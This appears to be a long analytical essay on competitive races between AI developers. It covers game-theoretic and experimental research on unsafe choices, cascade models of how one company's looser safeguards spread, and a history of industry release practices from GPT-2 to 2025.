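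The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the danger is so great that the expected value of reaching AGI becomes negative, yet firms still race. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that gets there first, but has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60. But if four rivals will race regardless, a firm that stays out still has an expected loss of 120. Joining gives it a one-in-five chance of the prize, which reduces its expected loss to 120 − 0.2 × 60 = 108.

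More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make development safer because firms can spend more on both safety and capability, according to an account of the research by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026). Above it, extra resources increase the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms are competing.

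In the example, a worse catastrophe would not deter the firm, since it would suffer the same loss by staying out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a higher catastrophic risk even widens the set of conditions in which firms race at an expected loss.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger until the leading firm gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but firms starting from level positions cannot sustain joint restraint. When the risk is high, restraint becomes an equilibrium and all-out racing stops being one. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, much as in an assurance game. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 6% if both kept pace with safety research. If they started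 level with safety research, both would prefer the slower pace once racing brought a risk of disaster above about 4% a year. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but it does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when the research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The disagreement is about whether a firm reduces the danger to itself by holding back. If two firms are level and neither has yet passed the limit of what is safe, whichever goes further creates the danger, so each has good reason to hold back. If several rivals will go ahead whatever a firm does, holding back protects it very little. A small group of leading developers should therefore find it much easier to hold back than a large one.

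One firm's restraint may still have some effect on its rivals. In the Chicago model, when a firm convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies a similar response among three companies. If all three race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If a common rule made all three spend less on capability research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down partially, and most of the benefit is lost. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

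### An experiment with paid participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short version of the repeated race. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

In every round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time and then saw what the other had done. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The table above gives the earnings per round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points.

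Unsafe choices also increased the risk of a "setback". A player who made only unsafe choices faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who made them half the time faced half that risk. Only players who won or tied for first place could suffer the setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rates of unsafe play were almost identical. They also expected people's attitude to risk to influence how often they played unsafely. They measured this attitude in a separate task, with a choice between gambles, and found no significant relationship. They added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group played somewhat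 less safely than the others.

Given their payoff calculations, the first of these results is surprising. Suppose each player must commit to being always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players expect 59 points each (half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 point). An unsafe player facing a safe one expects 121.6 points before the setback risk, so being safe is the best reply to a safe rival if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), which means a maximum risk of at least 0.52. Two unsafe players expect 68(1 − *p*) each, while a safe player facing an unsafe one expects 5.4, so being unsafe is the best reply to an unsafe rival up to a maximum risk of 0.92. Between 0.52 and 0.92, all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria, which makes this an assurance game.

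The last column of the table below applies the formula for required confidence to these figures.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 | Unsafe is always better |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 68% |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 3% |

If players had reasoned this way, those in the 60% group would have needed considerable trust in their opponents to be safe, while those in the 90% group would have needed almost none. Yet the two groups behaved alike. Confusion about the rules is an unlikely explanation, because everyone had to pass a comprehension test and could see their accumulated risk on the screen.

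A better explanation may be that players could change their choice from round to round. Against an opponent who always played safe, a player could make one unsafe choice in a nine-round race and win by half a step, with only about a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group. When Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the opponent's last move, always being safe was no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy was to start safe and then copy. This works partly because a player who stays half a step behind an unsafe opponent can never suffer the setback. A real AI catastrophe could also harm the company in second place.

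### What predicted unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose UNSAFE if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient, a change in log-odds, was 0.64 in one full version of the analysis and 0.61 in the other, which also accounted for each player's first move. For someone who had just played safe and was otherwise equally likely to choose either option, an unsafe move by the opponent would raise the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 65%.

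This fits conditional deference, but it does not show that one player's unsafe choice caused the other's. A player determined to be unsafe might provoke an opponent into unsafe play and then carry on, which would look like following the opponent. One player would still be reacting to the other, but not necessarily the one whose choice the analysis was predicting. The effect was also weaker in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. The coefficient in that analysis was 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

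The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just been safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to UNSAFE, but this was barely significant in one full version (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the relationship seemed to reverse, with those further ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

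An evolutionary model like the earlier one, in which players imitate successful strategies, reproduces the general pattern across the three risk levels only if it includes a lot of random behaviour. In its standard form, it predicts about 98% unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% at 90%, whereas people in both groups chose unsafe play 56% of the time.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game and compared their choices with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

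GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but its choices were less closely tied to its opponent's last move. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each choice from the state of the race. For people, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of its predictive power, compared with only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people on this measure, at 51%. Claude Opus 5's similar figure of 43% is misleading because the opponent's move merely revealed the risk level. Opus was playing against another copy of itself, and both copies were unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest.

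Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although some race models suggest it would. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races do not isolate the effect of adding competitors.

Language models probably don't understand such a game well enough for their choices to mean much. The researchers tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Choices also depended heavily on instructions. Telling a model that it was an executive with a high rather than a low appetite for risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Simulated races between language models are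 therefore poor evidence about how companies behave, though they may become relevant if companies let AI agents take part in release decisions.

### Experiments on conditional cooperation

Older experiments have also found a tendency to follow an opponent. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, strategies that copy the other player's last move are among those researchers most often infer when people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But copying in a repeated game may be purely strategic, since a player can hope to influence the other's next move.

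Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, removed that motive. They put 44 people into groups of four and gave each 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member of the group, so it produced 1.6 in total but earned the contributor less than keeping it would have. Participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, and they played only once. About half would contribute more if the others contributed more. Roughly 30% would contribute nothing, regardless of what the others did.

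Many people are therefore conditional cooperators even when they have nothing to gain from a rival's reaction. But most of those who matched the others did so incompletely, giving somewhat less than the average. Conditional cooperation can therefore decline without anyone deciding to abandon it. If everyone in a group gave 90% of what the others had given the round before, an initial contribution of 10 tokens would fall to about 3.5 after ten rounds.

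### From participants to companies

The race experiment shows that unsafe choices can be correlated within a pair even when the players are strangers with no shareholders, customers or reputation to worry about. It does not show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because every participant had a competitor and the same incentive to beat them, and there was no comparison group without competition.

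The players also saw exactly what their opponent had done, with the choice labelled SAFE or UNSAFE. A developer has to infer a rival's safeguards from incomplete public evidence, so it may loosen its own in response to a loosening that did not happen. In addition, only the players who took the risks could be hurt. Concern for the public might make company staff more careful than these players, or the company might be less careful because others would bear most of the harm.

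Companies also make such decisions through groups of people, over months, with lawyers and boards involved. This could make them less likely to react quickly to a rival, or it could give more influence to whoever in the company is most worried about losing. Neither experiment tested groups that had to agree on a decision.

Even if companies behaved like the participants, a single developer unwilling to cooperate could lead the others to loosen their release practices. In the public-goods experiment, about 70% of people were willing to cooperate to some extent. If each of six developers independently had a 70% chance of being willing, there would be about a 12% chance that all six were.

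Researchers could test whether an opponent's choice causes a player's choice by having participants play against a computer that chooses safe or unsafe play at random. They could also have teams decide together, hide some of the opponent's choices, and make unsafe play harm people outside the game.

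## How one developer's looser practice spreads

Conditional deferrers stay strict as long as the others do, so a cascade can only begin with a developer that loosens for some other reason. That developer might be seeking profit or trying to catch up, or it might be a careful company that has made a mistake.

### How careful developers can produce a careless release

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how honest mistakes can lead to a harmful action. In its model, any of several agents can take an action that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some error. If each relies on its own estimate, the action goes ahead as soon as one of them is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

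Suppose five developers could each release a type of model without a certain safeguard, and that doing so would be unsafe. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

None of these developers is selfish or biased toward release. Most of them will usually be right, but the most optimistic one determines what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Commercial pressure would worsen the problem for AI companies, since a company that stands to profit from a release has a motive to believe it is safe.

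The 41% figure assumes that the five developers make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed test, the chance of a bad release would be only 10%. The curse also matters less when a developer can undo its mistake, as it can by adding a missing filter but not after publishing a model's weights.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence before deciding, though they might still disagree. They could each demand stronger evidence than they would need if nobody else could act. To bring the group's chance of a bad release back down to 10%, each of the five would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2%. Or they could release only when a majority judged a release safe. Three of them would then have to be wrong for a bad release to happen, and the chance of that would be below 1%. American microbiologists did something similar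 in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

A developer can also allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone, by considering what it would imply if it were the only one in favour of a release. Suppose each developer's judgement is 90% reliable, and a release is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If one developer judges it safe and four others have assessed the same release and judged it unsafe, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is unsafe. In practice, the developer may not know whether its rivals held back out of caution or because their models weren't ready.

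Acting alone has sometimes turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought this would do no good. They suggest that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority in the past. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the problem does not affect all agents, since those who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. These arguments seem weaker for AI releases than for whistleblowing. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to release models, so there is probably little excess caution for the curse to offset.

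### Adoption thresholds

The curse can explain the first loose release, but not why anyone would copy it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how to work out how many people will follow. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The paper's main example is a riot, where each rioter is less likely to get arrested as the crowd grows. Unlike in the two-player games, people in this model can differ from one another and react to what others have already done.

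A developer's adoption threshold is the number of other developers that must have loosened their practice before it does the same. A developer that fears blame probably has a high threshold, because it does not want to be among the first. One that fears losing customers to a particular rival may have a threshold of 1.

Suppose six developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where a threshold is the number of other developers that must loosen their release practices before this one does. The developer at 0 loosens whatever the others do. That is enough for the developer at 1, their two examples are enough for the developer at 2, and so on until all six have loosened. If the second threshold is 2 instead of 1, the developer at 0 still loosens, but no one follows because every other developer needs at least two examples and sees only one.

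Granovetter made the same change to one person in a hypothetical crowd of 100, and the number of rioters fell from 100 to one. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, although the two crowds were almost identical. He therefore warned against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does. Likewise, an industry that stays strict after one company loosens its practices may be very close to loosening as a whole, and an industry that has loosened may consist mostly of reluctant companies.

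Extreme outcomes are common in this model. If each of the six developers is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 5, there is about a 33% chance that none of them loosens and a 36% chance that they all do.

A stalled cascade can also start again. Granovetter considered what happens if people give their friends' actions twice the weight of strangers'. If a developer with a threshold of 2 gives double weight to its closest competitor, and that competitor is the one that has loosened, the developer will loosen too and the rest will follow. Chance can have the same effect. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make a group's behaviour more predictable. In the stalled example, if one more developer loosens for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of cash, the rest will follow. If each of the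 five strict developers has a 5% chance of loosening this way at each release, there is a 92% chance that at least one will have done so after ten releases.

Nobody knows developers' thresholds, which probably vary by safeguard. The model is therefore more useful for showing how a cascade could happen than for predicting one.

### Treating a rival's release as evidence

Some developers might follow because they take a rival's release as a sign that releasing is safe. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how people who reason this way can all make the same mistake. In an information cascade, each person does best to copy earlier people, whatever their own evidence suggests. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model.

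*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives a simple version. When this is applied to AI, developers decide one after another whether to release a model without some safeguard. Before any testing, leaving it out is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each developer runs private tests that give the right answer two times in three. It can see what earlier developers did but not their test results, and it follows its own tests if the evidence is evenly balanced.

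1. The first developer releases if its tests look good.
2. The second developer can tell from this release that the first one's tests looked good. It releases if its own tests look good too. If they look bad, the evidence is balanced, so it follows its own tests and holds back.
3. If both have released, the third developer knows that both had good results. Even if its own tests look bad, the evidence is two to one in favour of safety, so it releases.
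4. The fourth developer learns nothing from the third one's release, because the third would have released whatever its tests showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position and also releases, as do all later developers.

If the release is unsafe, the chance that the first two developers both misjudge it is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance that both judge it correctly is 4/9. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two developers start again. The chance that everyone ends up copying an unsafe release is therefore (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9), or 20%. The chance is 29% in the 1992 version, where developers with balanced evidence in effect toss a coin.

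A cascade's error rate of one in five is still lower than the one in three a developer would get from its own tests alone. In a small industry, that rate is also close to the best developers could do by sharing their results, since the majority of five test results would be wrong 21% of the time. With fifteen results, the majority would be wrong only 9% of the time, while a long cascade would still be wrong about 20% of the time.

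False confidence may be a bigger problem for a handful of frontier developers. If five companies have released but only the first two releases depended on test results, the practice is 80% likely to be safe. A developer might put the figure at 97% by assuming that all five companies had independently found the practice safe. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this error "correlation neglect".

Developers may also stop testing. In the simple model, if tests cost anything, the second developer and all later ones have no reason to run them, because they can do just as well by copying the first. The whole industry then relies on the first developer's tests, which are wrong one time in three.

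A well-regarded leader can have a similar effect. If the first developer's tests are right 70% of the time and everyone else's are right 67% of the time, every later developer will copy the first even when its own tests give a different result. The industry is then wrong 30% of the time, even though its first developer has become slightly better at testing.

Developers also see rivals' releases more easily than rivals' decisions to hold back. The survey describes a model in which people know how many others have adopted something, but not how many refused or how many faced the choice earlier. In that model, a cascade can form only in favour of adoption.

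The simple model probably exaggerates how readily developers would ignore their own doubts. In it, they release whenever safety is more likely than not. If they all wanted to be 75% sure, none would release based on its own tests alone, and no cascade could start. If a less cautious developer went first and a second followed, a third with bad test results would still hold back, because it would estimate the chance of safety at only 67%. Real developers can also read each other's system cards. And they test different models, so one company's good results may be weak evidence that another's model is safe.

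### Small steps

Release practices can become much looser even if no developer makes a large change. Suppose five developers each relax a safeguard twice, and each change raises the total risk by 5% of its current level. After all ten changes, the risk is 63% higher (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63). After four more, it has almost doubled. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, because each company may reasonably consider its own contribution small while nobody notices the total.

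A gradual rise in risk can go unnoticed if each new model is compared only with the latest models already available, a danger that *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines. For example, if each change in release practice raises risk by 5%, this comparison shows only a 5% increase each time, however many changes came before. Against a fixed baseline, the increases compound, and a rule that risk must not rise by more than 20% would block the fourth change.

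People can also get used to each step. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI companies an idea from research on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. People originally had to show that a launch was safe, but by the end those who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe. Boeing similarly gave the flight-control software on its 737 MAX more power in several stages, judging each change acceptable.

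Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of AI models released without a catastrophe makes it harder to ask for stricter standards for the next. They add that a new technology has no mature standard to judge companies against, so whatever companies usually do becomes the standard. This can happen even when the people involved are competent and sincere and follow every rule.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence against this kind of drift. If the chance of a catastrophe starts at 1% per release and rises by 5% of its current level before each of the next ten releases, there is still an 88% chance that none of the ten causes one. But Barkett and colleagues studied only organisations that had disasters, and they accept that these cases show how drift works rather than how often it leads to disaster. Organisations may also relax precautions because they have learned that the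 precautions are unnecessary.

### How competitor clauses pass a change along

A developer can follow a rival toward looser practices without a competitor clause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, notes that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, others have a market incentive to do the same. A clause also gives them a justification, and may affect how many rivals must loosen their standards before they follow. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's former one both refer to a single other developer, so one rival is enough to meet the condition. If every developer had such a clause and used it whenever possible, one developer's looser practice would be enough to loosen the whole industry's at once.

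The unilateralist's curse is more serious when developers follow each other. In the example with five careful developers, there was a 41% chance that at least one would mistakenly release. If each developer follows any single rival, there is also a 41% chance that all five will loosen. If each waits until two rivals have loosened, that chance falls to 8%, and if each waits for three, to below 1%.

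OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival sets no minimum for its safeguards. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, a developer that promised to stay one point above its weakest rival could go down to 41 when that rival was at 40, and to 11 if the rival then dropped to 10. But two developers that both keep such a promise can't lead each other to weaken their safeguards, because neither may go below the other.

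That advantage disappears if they misjudge each other. Suppose two developers' safeguards both start at 100, each developer underestimates the other's by 10%, and each moves to two points above its estimate. One sees the other at 90 and moves to 92. The other sees this as about 83 and moves to 85. After five moves each, they are down to about 48, and they eventually settle near 20. Each believes throughout that it is the stricter of the two. OpenAI's actual clause should prevent this, because it applies only when a rival lacks comparable safeguards, and a gap of a few points would hardly count as lacking them.

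A change could also spread from one company to another through clauses with different wordings. Suppose a small laboratory publishes the weights of a model that is unusually good at biology. A company with a test like Meta's may then rate its own new model as less dangerous and release it with lighter safeguards. Microsoft's test could have a similar effect, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the company's risk assessment as dependent on other companies' risk tolerance. A third company that might have ignored the small laboratory now sees a large competitor with weaker safeguards and uses its own clause to match them.

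Williams and colleagues see a similar possibility with Meta. For models below its critical threshold, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks, which may lead it to choose lighter safeguards. Companies that compare their own models with Meta's could then reduce their safeguards too. Each company in the chain would be following its published policy. Once two of them had loosened their safeguards, each could cite the other as its reason for not tightening them again, even if the company that started the chain had restored its own.

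### What stops a cascade

A developer that never follows its rivals can stop a cascade, but only if others are waiting for its example. With thresholds from 0 to 5, if the developer at 3 refuses to loosen, only three developers loosen, because those at 4 and 5 never see enough examples. If the developer at 1 refuses, only one loosens. If the developer at 5 refuses, all the others still loosen. Firm commitments are therefore most valuable from the developers that are most easily tempted, which are probably the least likely to make them. If every developer after the first has a threshold of 1, a firm commitment by one of them doesn't stop any of the others from loosening.

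A fixed minimum limits how far a developer can loosen its practices, even if it doesn't stop the developer from following others. The two developers that misjudged each other would have stopped at 70 if both had promised never to go lower. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections regardless of competitors is such a minimum. A minimum can also stop a series of small steps, provided it refers to a particular protection or a fixed level of risk, because a promise to do at least as well as the industry would weaken as the industry's practices did.

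Better private evidence can break an information cascade. In the simple model, a developer that has seen two releases thinks there is an 80% chance that releasing is safe. If its own tests look bad, it will hold back only if they are more than 80% reliable. A bad result from tests that are 85% reliable would lower its estimate to 41%. Its decision to hold back could also influence others, since going against the trend can be a sign of strong evidence, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note.

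Public evidence can do the same, even if it is fairly weak. If an outside evaluator publishes bad results from tests no more reliable than one developer's own, the next developer's decision will again depend on its own tests, and it will hold back if those also look bad. According to the survey, a group also learns more when some people decide without seeing what others chose. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, the most junior judges voted first so that their seniors would not sway them. Developers could do something similar by recording their own judgement of a safeguard before looking at what their rivals do. But evidence about safety will not stop a company that follows its rivals to keep its customers.

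A visible accident affects companies with any of these motives, because it can change their view of the risk and make them fear blame or lost sales. Suppose that an unsafe release has a 20% chance of causing a visible accident within a year, and a safe one only a 1% chance. A developer that was 80% confident that a release was safe should be only 17% confident after an accident. But people have to be harmed first, and one accident may not be enough. A 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and a second crashed in March 2019 with the same software fault.

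### Whether loosening is harder to reverse

The threshold model doesn't predict a single outcome if the developer that started the cascade later becomes strict again. In Granovetter's simplest version, nobody can leave the riot, but he noted that if people can leave, their departures could set off a "reverse bandwagon". The table shows what happens if each developer stays loose only while the number of other loose developers is at least its threshold.

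| Thresholds | Developers that loosen | Developers still loose after the first becomes strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, never, 4, 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 5 |

In the top row, the developer at 5 no longer sees five loose rivals, so it becomes strict. The developer at 4 then does the same, and so on down to the developer at 1. In the bottom row, each of the remaining five developers still has four loose rivals and needs only one to stay loose. One company was enough to start this cascade, but five would have to become strict before the last one followed.

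Competitor clauses make the outcome in the bottom row more likely, because one careless rival is usually enough to trigger them. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, by contrast, applies only when all its close rivals are careful.

Commercial pressure also makes loosening harder to reverse, since the first company to restore a costly safeguard bears that cost alone. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch observed in 1992 that conformity driven by payoffs or penalties becomes more robust the longer it lasts. If Barkett and colleagues are right, staff who want to restore a safeguard will also have to prove that its absence is dangerous, although nobody had to prove that removing it was safe.

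Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch thought that a little new information could end an information cascade, because it still depends on the evidence of the first few people, however many have joined since. They concluded that people can rapidly reverse wrong decisions made this way. In one of their examples, the share of 84 growers in a New Mexico village using a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because the corn yielded three times as much. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. People may be slower to change their minds if they mistake copied decisions for independent ones, because a longer cascade then makes them more confident.

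Many AI safeguards are also technically easy to restore. A company can switch a filter back on in a day if it still has the software and the staff to run it, though rebuilding a testing team might take months. So a developer that dropped a safeguard because it thought its rivals had shown this to be safe could restore it soon after learning that it wasn't. A developer that dropped one to keep its customers may need its rivals to restore theirs too. Any developer that has published a model's weights can be stricter with its next model, but people will go on using the old one.

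## The record of loosening

When several developers loosen their release practices within a few months of each other, they may be imitating one another or responding to the same pressure. AI companies share many investors, suppliers, customers and governments, so their practices could change together even if none paid attention to its rivals. Persuading a leader to stay strict should help the whole industry if the others are imitating it, but would change only that company if they are all responding to impatient investors.

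### Telling imitation from a common cause

The order in which companies loosen their release practices doesn't by itself show who followed whom. Companies under the same pressure rarely act on the same day, so whichever acts first will look like the leader. A company may also loosen because it expects a rival to, in which case the company reacting moves first.

Comparing which safeguards two companies dropped can help show whether one imitated the other. Suppose each has five safeguards it could drop. If a shared pressure led each company to drop one at random, their choices would match 20% of the time, while an imitator might match the first company 80% of the time. A match would then multiply the odds of imitation by four. In practice, a match should count for less, because companies under the same pressure will tend to drop the same expensive safeguards.

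Imitators should also respond most to their closest competitors, whereas a new law affects every company it covers. If the first company restores a safeguard, its imitators have a reason to restore theirs, but companies that loosened because of investor pressure do not while that pressure continues. A company's stated reason for loosening is weaker evidence than these patterns.

Money is probably the most plausible common cause. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety frameworks once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Gallagher revisits this prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies.

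Several AI companies may also loosen their release practices for reasons internal to each, without a shared pressure or an example to copy. Barkett and colleagues, who studied how organisations get used to small departures from safe practice, cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

### GPT-2 and the groups that copied it

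In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Researchers at the time usually published their models in full. OpenAI was therefore trying to establish a stricter norm, and other groups had to decide whether to follow it.

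In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that other developers had adopted staged releases similar to its own for GPT-2, naming Hugging Face and, jointly, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. It had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built a copy of the full model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, because he decided that publishing would make it harder for researchers to be cautious in future, when the danger might be greater.

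On 22 August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. The copy took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and they argued that withholding the model did little good when others could make one so easily. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September.

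OpenAI published its full-size model about eleven weeks after the first copy of that size appeared. It said in November that it had kept to its original plan even though others had released larger models, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The copies' influence on the final release is hard to judge. The delay could show a developer staying strict after rivals had loosened, but OpenAI had always intended the restrictions to be temporary, and it had said in May that it took into account how soon others were likely to replicate the model.

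The stricter norm only partly gave way afterwards. In 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a controlled online service, although this also let it charge for access. That same year, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, which instead went on to publish the weights of similar models.

### ChatGPT, Bard and Claude

Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021, but the public still had only limited access to it when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, reportedly told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because of the risk to its reputation. By January, according to The New York Times, Google had said in a company presentation that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take in releasing AI. It also planned a faster route through its internal reviews.

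Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Bloomberg reported the next month that employees had criticised Bard's answers as dangerous or useless before the launch, and that the head of AI governance had overruled her team, which had judged that Bard was not ready. She replied that the decision had not been hers alone, and Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

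Google's response to ChatGPT is strong evidence of following. Google was reacting to a rival's release that directly threatened its search business, and it planned to change the reviews that had slowed its own chatbots. But ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months, also showed how many people wanted a chatbot. Google might have hurried just as much if it had learned this from a market survey. So the episode shows that a rival's release can make a company accept more risk, but not that Google did so because it thought the release had made Google's own caution pointless.

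Anthropic gave a reason closer to that one. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In an essay published in March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models was smaller. This is an early form of the argument from marginal risk, made six months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, and the clearest case here of a developer citing its rivals' progress as a reason for its own release. Anthropic also had commercial reasons, since it needed revenue and investment to train larger models.

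The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT when it did partly because some of its executives worried that other companies would release chatbots first. Anthropic could have done so but was holding its chatbot back. OpenAI may therefore have moved first partly because it underestimated a competitor's restraint. In an assurance game, this kind of mistake can lead players to the outcome they like less.

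### Shorter tests and missing reports in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous capabilities, after previously giving them months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testing lasted six months before the model's release in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was balancing speed and thoroughness well.

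Safety tests had started to get shorter before 2025. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week that May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for AI developers, cites this report and a May 2025 CNBC report about companies putting products ahead of safety. The paper concludes that competition "is driving a race to the bottom", but neither report traces one company's changes to another's.

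Three companies also released models without a timely safety report in 2025:

| Company and model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | About three weeks later | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate report | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July | About six weeks later | None at the time |

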